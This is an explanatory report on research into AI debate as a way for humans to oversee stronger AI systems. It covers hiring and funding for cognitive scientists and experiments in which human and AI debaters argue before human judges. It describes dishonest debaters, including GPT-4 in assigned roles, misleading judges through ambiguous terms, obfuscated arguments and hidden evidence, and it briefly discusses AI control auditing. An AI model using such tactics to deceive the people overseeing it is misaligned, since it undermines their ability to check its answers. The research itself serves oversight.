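Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, which later advertised a single post to help with experiments on people. One cognitive scientist with the right training, who had spent several years looking for ways to contribute, guessed that the field offered between zero and two such openings a year. That is one person's impression, but it fits the few posts that organisations are known to have advertised.

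Google DeepMind has since had cognitive scientists on its staff. Sophie Bridgers worked there on how human raters and AI assistants could best share the job of checking a model's output. This is close to the work Irving and Askell had in mind, although it concerns help for raters rather than debate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists another cognitive scientist, Sydney Levine, as a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. She studies moral judgement, which would interest an AI developer even if nobody had proposed debate. Google DeepMind's own large debate study, which Kenton and colleagues published in 2024, used weaker AI models as judges. That kind of study needs no human participants, so it creates no work for specialists in studying people.

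Askell moved to Anthropic. A researcher there described work based on the 2018 proposal and on a newer agenda from New York University and Anthropic in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, and thanked more than two dozen people, including Askell and Irving. These acknowledgements are good evidence that ideas moved with the people who had them, but they are not evidence that Anthropic hired social scientists to study judges.

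The link to outside academics is clearer. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same agenda, named debates between AI systems with a human moderator as the group's main line of research, and traced it to the 2018 proposal and later work by Irving, Askell, Barnes and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Michael and colleagues, the New York University group that tested debate with science fiction stories, carried out part of this programme with human judges. Experiments like those Irving and Askell had called for took place, but language-model researchers led them, and no AI company had to create a post for a psychologist.

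### Hiring for other reasons

AI companies have reasons other than debate to employ social scientists. According to the introduction to the published version of Askell's 2018 talk, teaching an AI system about human preferences takes a great deal of data, which social scientists are well qualified to provide. Every developer that uses RLHF needs this data, and needs people to choose the raters, write their instructions and find out why they disagree.

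Another reason is research on what AI does to society. In a 2024 advertisement for a *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, preserved on a job board, OpenAI described a team with backgrounds in law, philosophy, economics and political science, among other fields. The team measured and forecast OpenAI's effects on the world and recommended policies to the company and others. Irving and Askell had invited people from several of the same disciplines, so a count of social scientists at OpenAI would include this team. But the team studied the consequences of AI systems, while Irving and Askell wanted people to study the judgements used to train them.

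A job is therefore evidence for the debate explanation only if the work includes experiments on how people supervise AI. OpenAI's 2019 job notice meets that condition, DeepMind's post for human experiments may meet it, and the policy post does not. Levine's research and general ratings collection fall in between, because their results could improve a debate judge even if nobody did the work with debate in mind.

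### Posts at the UK AI Security Institute

Irving, one of the two people behind the 2019 call, became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches how to make them safe. In that role he could influence public spending on the subject.

The institute's alignment team set out its plans in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, a 2025 research agenda that begins with debate. The team sketches the argument that a developer would have to make for a method's safety, finds the gaps, and turns each gap into a problem that specialists outside AI safety could solve. For debate, a developer would have to defend four claims:

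1. Training has taught the AI systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when they play it well.
3. The systems will behave in much the same way after release.
4. Being right most of the time is enough for safety.

The second claim depends on the judge. The team accepted that people may be reliably wrong on some topics, or that a debater may find dependable ways to manipulate them. Irving has proposed a change to the rules of debate to address this problem. The team also listed how to organise the human judging as an unsolved problem.

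The team planned to fund outside experts on these problems, which may explain why the institute's spending on cognitive science is easier to see than its recruitment. The team invited cognitive scientists and "people who could run human experiments" to get in touch, along with machine learning researchers, complexity theorists and game theorists. Mathematics had a larger place in the plan. The team thought existing problems could keep ten times as many theorists busy, but gave no such estimate for people who study judges.

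The institute does employ cognitive scientists. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for an academic workshop, gives the posts of two of them. Konstantinos Voudouris is a cognitive scientist on the alignment team and also holds a research post at the University of Cambridge. Christopher Summerfield, professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, is a research director responsible for societal impacts. Voudouris's post is the closest match to what Irving and Askell asked for. Summerfield also writes about alignment, but his role fits the societal explanation at least as well.

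### The Alignment Project's call for cognitive scientists

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research with more than £15 million (about $20 million) from governments, companies and charities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants of up to £1 million for researchers "across disciplines from computer sciences to cognitive science". The fund was large for this field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the previous year.

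The research problems in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* are the best evidence that the 2019 paper influenced what funders were willing to pay for. The institute wrote that Irving and Askell's early thinking inspired the first group of problems, and that their ideas also applied to methods other than debate.

That first group concerns systematic human error. It covers cases where a model knows more about a task than the people rating its work, who may have help from weaker AI systems. Each output is good or bad, even if nobody can tell which at the time. The institute asked how a developer could train the model on these fallible ratings and still get good outputs. Applicants could study whether raters should have more time or discuss their choices first, whether they ask the model useful questions, and whether they ignore an AI assistant or follow it blindly. Only the last of the eight problems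 concerns debate itself, in which one copy of a strong model criticises another and people have to work out which is right.

One proposal was to give confident raters more weight. Suppose that raters make independent errors and know how reliable they are. When right and wrong are equally likely in advance, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, roughly eleven times the 0.2 given to one who is right 55% of the time. However, if people are most confident where they share a bias, the same rule gives their mistakes extra weight, and it takes an experiment to find out how often that happens.

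The second group comes closest to the 2019 proposal. The institute wanted people to stand in for AI models that are not yet good enough to follow a method of oversight. It suggested small trials to improve the design of such studies, and tests of whether a slight change in the input alters the result. It also asked for new work on cross-examination, a rule that OpenAI's team had introduced in 2019 to stop debaters exploiting ambiguity, but that later human experiments had not used. The institute also suggested trying prover-estimator debate, a newer version of the game meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can locate. Nobody had tested that version experimentally when the institute published the call.

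The third group, human auditing, deals with problems that would remain even if every developer gave up on debate, because it comes from a different line of research called AI control. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its developers. Automatic filters pick out suspicious actions, and a person checks them before anyone takes a costly step. Nearly everything the auditor sees may be harmless. If one action in 1,000 were malicious, an auditor who checked 200 a day would see about one in a working week, and would have to be paying attention when it came. The institute wanted trials of ways to keep auditors alert and of AI tools to help them read unfamiliar code.

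### The first 60 grants

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and 60 won grants. By then new partners had raised the fund to £27 million. OpenAI, which had set out to hire its own social scientists in 2019, supplied £5.6 million of it.

Two of the fund's seven advisers came from cognitive science, as the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) records. They were Levine and Marcelo Mattar, who teaches psychology and neural science at New York University. The institute also named cognitive science among the fields of the winning projects, but gave no figure for its share and described only three awards in detail:

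- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system that keeps track of how trustworthy its sources are. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Part of their project models how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time.
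- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the training of AI models more predictable.

None of these is an experiment on human judges. Bergemann and Morris come closest because they deal with users' preferences, but they use economic theory. *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports another grant, to the economists Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, for "Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust". The title suggests an interest in when people should rely on an AI system, but it doesn't establish that the two will observe anyone doing so.

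The funding may also have been a one-off. When UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open that summer. Its undated page *The Alignment Project*, which describes the first round as complete, says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. First-round grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. That is enough for a good experiment or a few years of someone's salary, but a cognitive scientist deciding whether to change fields would also want to know what comes afterwards.

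### The wider case for cognitive science in 2026

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and three colleagues, including Irving and Summerfield, restate and broaden the argument for recruiting cognitive and social scientists. They point out that alignment training relies on human judgement throughout. People select data, express preferences, audit finished systems and monitor them in use, yet researchers have hardly examined how people make these judgements. The paper identifies five bottlenecks in human supervision.

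| Bottleneck | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | A rater's choice between two answers changes when a third, irrelevant one appears beside them |
| Plural and contested values | Raters from different cultures disagree about what a good answer would be |
| Limited attention and throughput | An auditor misses a rare attack after checking hundreds of harmless actions |
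| Limited counterfactual reasoning | A rater can't work out what would have happened if the AI system had acted differently |
| Expertise-limited verification | A judge can't tell whether a program will work by reading it |

Debate mainly addresses the last of these. An honest debater might also correct a judge's bias or point out a consequence the judge missed. But two debaters can't settle which community's values should prevail, and reading a debate takes more time than rating a single answer. Someone who accepts all five bottlenecks therefore has good reason to hire cognitive scientists but no particular reason to choose debate. Irving had tied the need for social scientists closely to debate in 2019, but by 2026 he and his co-authors could argue for hiring them without relying on it.

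The workshop proposal by Voudouris and colleagues for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 conference shows the same change. They planned a half-day meeting with six talks, a panel and group discussions. They posed four questions: what AI systems should be aligned to, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how dealing with AI changes people's values, and what human feedback really measures. Debate belongs under the second question, but no talk has it in the title. The last item on the programme included information about funding from the UK institute.

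The organisers wrote that cognitive science had so far had "a limited role in shaping how frontier AI systems are developed and deployed". Two of the five work at the institute and are well placed to know. But they were also trying to recruit colleagues, which gave them a reason to stress the gap, and they offered no count of posts. The newest work they cited on this point dates from 2023, and one of the others is Irving and Askell's paper, which can't show what happened after it came out. Still, their judgement agrees with the rest of the evidence. If AI companies had hired many social scientists to study human supervision, people organising a meeting on that subject would probably have noticed.

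### What the work involves

The fullest account of the daily work comes from OpenAI's 2019 team. In each round, the researchers ran a few debates and checked whether the judges chose the right answer. If the judges were right, the researchers tried to break the method with harder questions, more debates or cleverer liars. Otherwise, they had to describe exactly what had gone wrong and invent a rule to prevent it that was simple enough for people to follow.

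The researchers spent much of their effort finding questions that the debaters understood thoroughly but intelligent judges often got wrong. Sometimes a question looked suitable until someone built the dishonest case and found that the "wrong" answer was quite reasonable. The team then had to reword or drop the question. A psychologist would call this piloting, or doing trial runs before an experiment, but the researchers also had to know enough physics to tell a subtle error from a sound argument.

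The UK institute's call implies a more familiar job of recruiting participants, comparing two ways of collecting their judgements and analysing the results. At an AI company, the same person may also need to be an engineer. One applicant for DeepMind's post in human experiments reported that the early stages of hiring covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, with no questions about research on people.

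## Experiments with human debaters and human judges

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and New York University ran debates in which people played the AI systems, as Irving and Askell had proposed. OpenAI's debates about physics kept failing, and the researchers added a new rule after each failure. Two studies at New York University found that written arguments did not help judges answer questions about a story. A third study, with skilled debaters and judges who could ask questions, found that debate did help. Language models can now argue well enough to replace the human debaters, but the findings about human judges still matter.

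### OpenAI's physics debates

The OpenAI team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing.

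Barnes and colleagues also tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read. They preferred physics questions because judges had to deal with unfamiliar concepts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

This was a higher standard than in the original plan, which was to compare debate with two baselines, the judge's answer before reading anything and the judge's answer after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. In theory honesty should win nearly every time, and a small improvement over a baseline would not show that it did.

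Finding suitable judges was also difficult. The team eventually gave candidates a short test and accepted those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful readers who would still find the debates hard.

In the early debates, the two sides exchanged statements of up to 350 characters in any form they liked. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the liar asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges lost track of which points each side had answered. Barnes told AXRP that closer reading would not have solved the problem. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a judge who knows no physics can't tell which accusation to pursue.

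Liars also won by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking this approach never got to present a better one. The team therefore required both debaters to set out their own arguments at the same time and then let each attack the other's.

Under the new rules, an argument consisted of two to four explicit claims and could be at most 250 characters long. The opponent could object to one of the claims or to the way they fitted together. If the first debater rejected the objection, that disagreement could become the subject of the next round. The rounds continued until no disputed objections remained or the debate reached its limit. The judge then decided the last, narrow disagreement, and the debater who won it won the debate.

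Someone had to choose which disagreement to pursue. The debaters knew where the real mistake was, but a dishonest debater could use the choice to waste time. On the AXRP podcast, Barnes described a solution in which the debater who chooses gives up a small part of their score. An honest debater can give up points several times and still win, because the path leads to a visible error. A dishonest debater who keeps choosing never recovers the lost points, because they never find an error in an honest argument.

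### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Short, explicit claims made it harder to avoid a question but easier to exploit an ambiguous word. In one debate, the liar argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement is the volume of water that an object pushes aside. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it:

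- If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that the water will spill.
- If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase.

The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. An honest debater could explain the trick, but Barnes and colleagues found that this was unreliable within the character limit. They expected the problem to be worse with concepts less familiar than volume.

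The researchers introduced cross-examination to keep debaters from changing what their claims meant. Whenever an AI debater makes a claim, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. The opponent can ask several times and show the judge any inconsistent answers.

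The team illustrated this with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight, but the liar says nine, claiming that there are five up to 10. There are really only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar gets five by counting 2, 3 and 5, then adding two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" excludes 5, the only such prime is 7. If it includes 5, the liar has counted 5 twice. The argument is wrong either way, but the honest debater has to know which meaning the liar intends before deciding what to attack.

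A person cannot be saved and copied, so when an answer in cross-examination surprised the opponent, the human debaters were supposed to go back to the earlier round, agree on the meaning and replay the debate from there. This depended on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. The team also designed a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer the same question, but had not tried it when they described the rules.

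The team also changed the judge's task to choosing the better of two answers, because some claims are hard to call true or false, such as "the king of France is bald" when France has no king. An honest debater could then express uncertainty and still beat a confident opponent by showing that the confidence was unjustified.

Barnes acknowledged to AXRP that "better" brings in the judge's own values. In American policy debate, a student competition, some teams argue that judges are morally obliged to vote for them, whatever the facts. An AI debater might likewise persuade a judge to ignore the instructions. Barnes said the team had mostly assumed judges would follow instructions and had not thought much about what would happen if they didn't.

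### Where the dishonest debater still won

Cross-examination seemed to help in several debates, but it failed against another kind of false argument. Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. The false case used Bernoulli's principle, under which a fluid at a constant height has lower pressure where it flows faster. She was confident that the conclusion was wrong because, without friction, it would have made a perpetual motion machine possible, but she couldn't find the faulty step. Under the team's rules, an argument counted as sound if the opponent could not show where it failed, so the debater making the false case would win.

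This was an early case of an obfuscated argument. By the end of 2020, the researchers believed that a liar could construct one for every physics question they were studying, and they had no rule to prevent this. Barnes told AXRP that the team had written a number of these arguments and judged that they would work, but had not robustly shown this by experiment.

That caution applies to most of the programme. Barnes and colleagues explained each failure in detail but did not report how often each trick worked or how much each new rule improved the judges' accuracy. Their examples are enough to show that a trick is possible, but not that a rule has stopped it.

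### Written arguments about a story

The New York University researchers ran the kind of large statistical comparison that OpenAI had abandoned. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

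The debaters were 14 experienced freelance writers, hired to read the stories and argue for the answers they were assigned. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers were harder to argue for.

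The 194 judges were Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the evidence. Some saw only the complete story, some saw the story and the extracts, and some saw the story, the extracts and both arguments. The researchers had picked wrong answers that fooled hurried readers, that careful readers considered the most tempting, or that met both conditions. The table shows the judges' accuracy for each group of questions.

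| What the judge saw | Wrong answer met both conditions | Fooled hurried readers only | Tempted careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and extracts | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, extracts and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

In all three groups, judges did best when they saw the extracts without any arguments. Pointing judges to the right part of the story helped them, but explaining it did not.

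There is only weak evidence for the obvious explanation, the time limit. In pilot tests, judges who saw the arguments did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. In the main experiment, judges in this condition gave half of their answers within 57 seconds of starting the clock. The researchers acknowledged, however, that even two minutes may have been so short that people rushed.

Mistrust may have played a part. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some of them after being misled. This was reasonable, since one argument in every pair was for a false answer. But the judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they didn't. Judges also slightly favoured longer arguments. Every ten extra words raised an answer's share of the choices by about 1.2 percentage points, even though the arguments for right and wrong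 answers were about equally long.

Parrish and colleagues thought the format might be to blame. The two writers had worked independently, so the judges never saw a refutation.

### Adding a second turn

In a follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a second turn by asking ten writers to answer the existing arguments. They also chose their judges more carefully, trying out 32 freelancers and keeping the 16 who did best. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgement.

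The judges could now decline to answer. At first, the payments made it worthwhile to answer if a judge was at least 60% sure. The researchers later changed the payments so that a judge needed to be 75% sure, because some people disliked appearing indecisive. The comparison was again between judges who saw the story and extracts and judges who also saw the arguments. These are the results after the second turn:

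| Payment scheme | What the judge saw | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth answering at 60% | Story and extracts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Worth answering at 60% | Story, extracts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Worth answering at 75% | Story and extracts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Worth answering at 75% | Story, extracts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference. With only 16 judges, the study could have missed a small benefit, but the measured effect under the first scheme was slightly harmful.

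The arguments themselves seem to have been good. The researchers read four of the stories and rated the arguments out of ten for how close they came to the best case possible. Every type averaged more than seven. The researchers also found that 90% of the replies supporting right answers, and 85% of those supporting wrong ones, clearly responded to the opposing argument.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the questions were the problem instead. Some had one answer that was plainly false, which put its defender at a serious disadvantage. Others asked about things like a story's mood, where both answers were defensible and one was merely better. On these questions, a judge could accept a reasonable argument for the "wrong" answer and still lose a point.

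### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues used the same collection of questions but changed almost everything else. The judge could no longer see the story. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They all took turns debating and judging, but no one judged two questions about the same story.

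A debate began with the judge stating how likely each answer seemed. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. In later rounds they replied in turn, with up to 750 characters each, of which 250 could be quotations. After every round, the judge could ask questions and had to update the probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge also decided when to stop. The judge's score was

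score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Ignoring the cost of extra rounds, a judge who gave the right answer 90% scored about −0.15, one who gave it 50% scored −1, and one who gave it 10% scored about −3.3. The formula rewards honest probabilities and punishes confident mistakes severely. The scores determined only a place on a leaderboard, because the judges earned an hourly wage.

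One debate was about a spy story called "The Cool War". The question was why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The honest debater quoted a report that the arrested Cubans blamed "a fat little Russian", and the liar quoted Pashkov saying at the sale that his side favoured any disturbance near the United States. The judge put 70% on the wrong answer and asked whether the Russian was Pashkov. The honest debater then found a line where Pashkov called himself short and fat, and a passage where he left the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. Both events came after the sale, and the liar had no reply. The judge finished with 99% on the right answer. In a consultancy about the same question, the adviser argued for the wrong answer and the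 judge accepted it.

The researchers chose that example because it shows the difference clearly. The results from all 413 sessions, which included some with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human debaters or adviser, were less dramatic:

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
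| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy, and the debate transcripts were about a third shorter. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have reached only about 92.5% accuracy because some of the questions were flawed. Debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, which suggests that the judges were not reading enough of it to answer for themselves.

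The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also imperfect, because the debates began in February 2023 but the consultancy format was not ready until June, and the group of participants changed in the meantime. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges (p = 0.049). This is reasonable evidence that debate helped, but a similar experiment could easily find a much smaller benefit.

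### The judges' mistakes

The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes. A single session could have several.

| Cause | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear honest argument | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
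| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | – | 52% |

The accuracy figures imply only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, so a few sessions could change these percentages considerably. The last row still fits the reason for having an opponent, who has read the story and wants the judge to see any passage the other side hides. With a consultant, the judge has to guess that a hidden passage exists and ask for it. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

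Some of the judges' mistakes look easy to prevent. A quarter of the debates that judges got wrong ended after one round, before either side could respond to the other's opening statement. In another 8%, the judge ended the debate immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could challenge the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggested requiring one more round in both situations.

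The researchers also found the honest debaters' mistakes encouraging, because better debaters should make fewer of them. But they acknowledged that better debaters would also lie more skilfully, so it is not clear which side would gain more.

Judges were overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident at the end of a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, said that judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. He found the 84% accuracy reassuring, but worrying because students had needed several hours a week for months, and frequent discussion of how to improve, to reach it.

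The judges' accuracy varied a good deal. The two best judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. This supports Irving and Askell's hope that researchers could find unusually good judges. However, the researchers identified the best judges by their results in these same debates, so some of them may just have been lucky. A fairer test would select the best judges and then give them new debates.

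### The weaker result with GPT-4

With GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much lower on engaging with its opponent's arguments.

GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. They learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story, which could reveal the right answer. Consultancy is meant to represent the danger of a persuasive expert who lies, and that danger was largely missing with GPT-4, so the test was fairly easy.

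When skilled people argued instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues found this hopeful, because if the trend continued, debate would become more useful as AI systems improved. But neither change was statistically significant, and two points are too few to establish a trend. GPT-4 also differed from the students in more than skill. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which the researchers suggested might partly explain why it lied so badly.

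### Why the studies disagree

In the two New York University studies that found no benefit, judges could search the story themselves and answered correctly about 70% of the time without any arguments, so debate had to improve on that. In the university's later study, judges could see only what the debaters quoted, and most began at close to 50%. The 84% is therefore not comparable with the earlier figures.

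The studies also used different comparison conditions. Parrish and colleagues found that arguments don't help a judge who already has the extracts, while Michael and colleagues found that judges do better with two opposing experts than with one who may be lying, and both findings can be true. The later study had no condition in which judges saw quotations without arguments, so it can't show how much the arguments themselves contributed. Quotations can't be the whole explanation, because consultants provided more of them and their judges did worse, though dishonest consultants chose quotations to support only one side.

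Length is another possible explanation, though probably not a sufficient one. The successful debates lasted only 2.7 rounds on average, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an experiment with AI debaters, judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Whether the debaters know when the debate will end may matter more. In the two-turn study, debaters could lie in their final statements without being challenged. In the later study, the judge could always ask for another round.

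The judge's questions probably helped. In pilot debates where the judge stayed silent, Michael and colleagues found that nobody corrected judges' basic misunderstandings, and that debaters repeated arguments because they couldn't tell whether they had won them. Honest debaters also stopped too early because their case seemed clearer to them than to the judge. Irving had lost one of OpenAI's first expert debates in much the same way. But these were impressions from trial runs, and no study compared silent judges with judges who asked questions under otherwise equal conditions.

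The effect of the debaters' skill is hard to isolate because the researchers made several changes at once. The freelance writers produced good arguments but wrote them alone, while the students practised against each other for months and discussed the debates that went wrong. Each of these changes might explain the better result.

In the debates about stories, Michael and colleagues also saw little sign of obfuscated arguments, the problem that had stopped OpenAI. An honest debater can often answer a false claim about a plot by quoting the passage that contradicts it, but a false claim about physics may depend on a long chain of reasoning with no such passage to quote. Success with stories therefore doesn't show that debate would have worked on the questions on which it failed in 2020.

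### What people can show in place of AI systems

Irving and Askell had argued that a trick that works for a human liar is a warning about AI systems, so OpenAI's findings are useful even without success rates. A human liar's failure means much less, because the students may have missed a better lie or given up too soon. Michael and colleagues pointed out that reading the transcripts would not show whether this had happened. A reader would have to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

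Barnes told AXRP that she did not expect to provide strong assurance that a set of rules would be safe with powerful AI systems. She hoped to support the trials with arguments that a rule excludes a whole class of dishonest strategies. Experiments would then only have to test whether people decide correctly when given what they need to do so.

Human debaters are also slow and expensive. The New York University team took almost a year to go from its first pilots to final results, and collected 250 human sessions.

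The judges' mistakes may well recur when a machine is arguing, but the studies left out the important difficulty of correcting beliefs a judge already holds. The stories were fictional, and in 91% of the human and AI sessions with hidden stories, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people with prior beliefs, many of them mistaken, about real technologies. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates between AI systems.

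## Experiments with AI debaters and human judges

Irving and Askell's 2019 paper proposed using people as debaters because machine learning was "currently too primitive to do many interesting tasks". Language models are now capable enough for researchers to test debate as the 2018 proposal intended, with AI debaters and a human judge. In three large tests, human judges were right in 88%, 70% and 58% of debates. The differences probably depend more on what the judges could check than on how well the models argued.

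Models can now argue at least as well as very good human debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and asked them to change people's minds about British policy in text conversations. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. They shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

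The models' advantage came from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. Debate experiments usually limit each argument to 100 or 150 words, so a model probably has little advantage over a champion there. But it can replace the champion and argue in thousands of debates. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can compete in and win complete two-team policy debates.

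### The first large positive result

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the New York University group's hidden-story design, with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters. The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Software again verified their quotations, and a consultant could again write twice as much as one debater.

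The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They did not select judges by accuracy, because a developer supervising a stronger system would not know the right answers. Irving and Askell had hoped for this kind of selection method.

The main test used 47 questions and 953 human judgements. The researchers also used AI models as judges.

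| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the gain over an unaided judge is approximate. The advantage over consultancy is better supported. In earlier trials with different questions and instructions, human judges were right in 86% to 92% of debates, and debate beat consultancy every time the researchers compared them. This is stronger evidence than the New York University group's narrowly significant result with human debaters.

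Judges who could comment or ask questions after each round were as accurate as those who read a finished transcript. This counts against Irving's view that the judge needs to talk, although a story leaves less room for misunderstanding than the question about random algorithms in the debate he lost.

Khan and colleagues read every session that ended in a wrong verdict. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked important evidence. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the decisive passage out of a dishonest adviser.

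Judges' confidence also predicted their accuracy. When the researchers counted only verdicts from finished transcripts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy on all questions to between 95% and 98%.

### Whether persuasive debaters help the truth

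The debate proposal depends on honest debaters benefiting more from improvement than dishonest ones. Khan and colleagues tested this by making their models more persuasive without retraining them. In the most effective method, the debater wrote several versions of an argument, and another model chose the one most likely to convince a judge.

One debate was about whether a story's narrator admires a man he suspects of posing as an alien. The selecting model received each candidate argument with a dummy reply stating only that the opponent was wrong. The model gave one candidate a 99.98% chance of winning and another about 95%, so the debater used the first. Neither the judge nor the selecting model had access to the story, and the selecting model was not told which answer was right.

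The researchers then held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection. They gave each debater an Elo rating, E, the kind of score that chess players have. The ratings predict how often debater A will beat debater B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 when it chose the best of 16 arguments, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a rating of 0 when it used its first attempt. These ratings imply that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 69% of debates between them.

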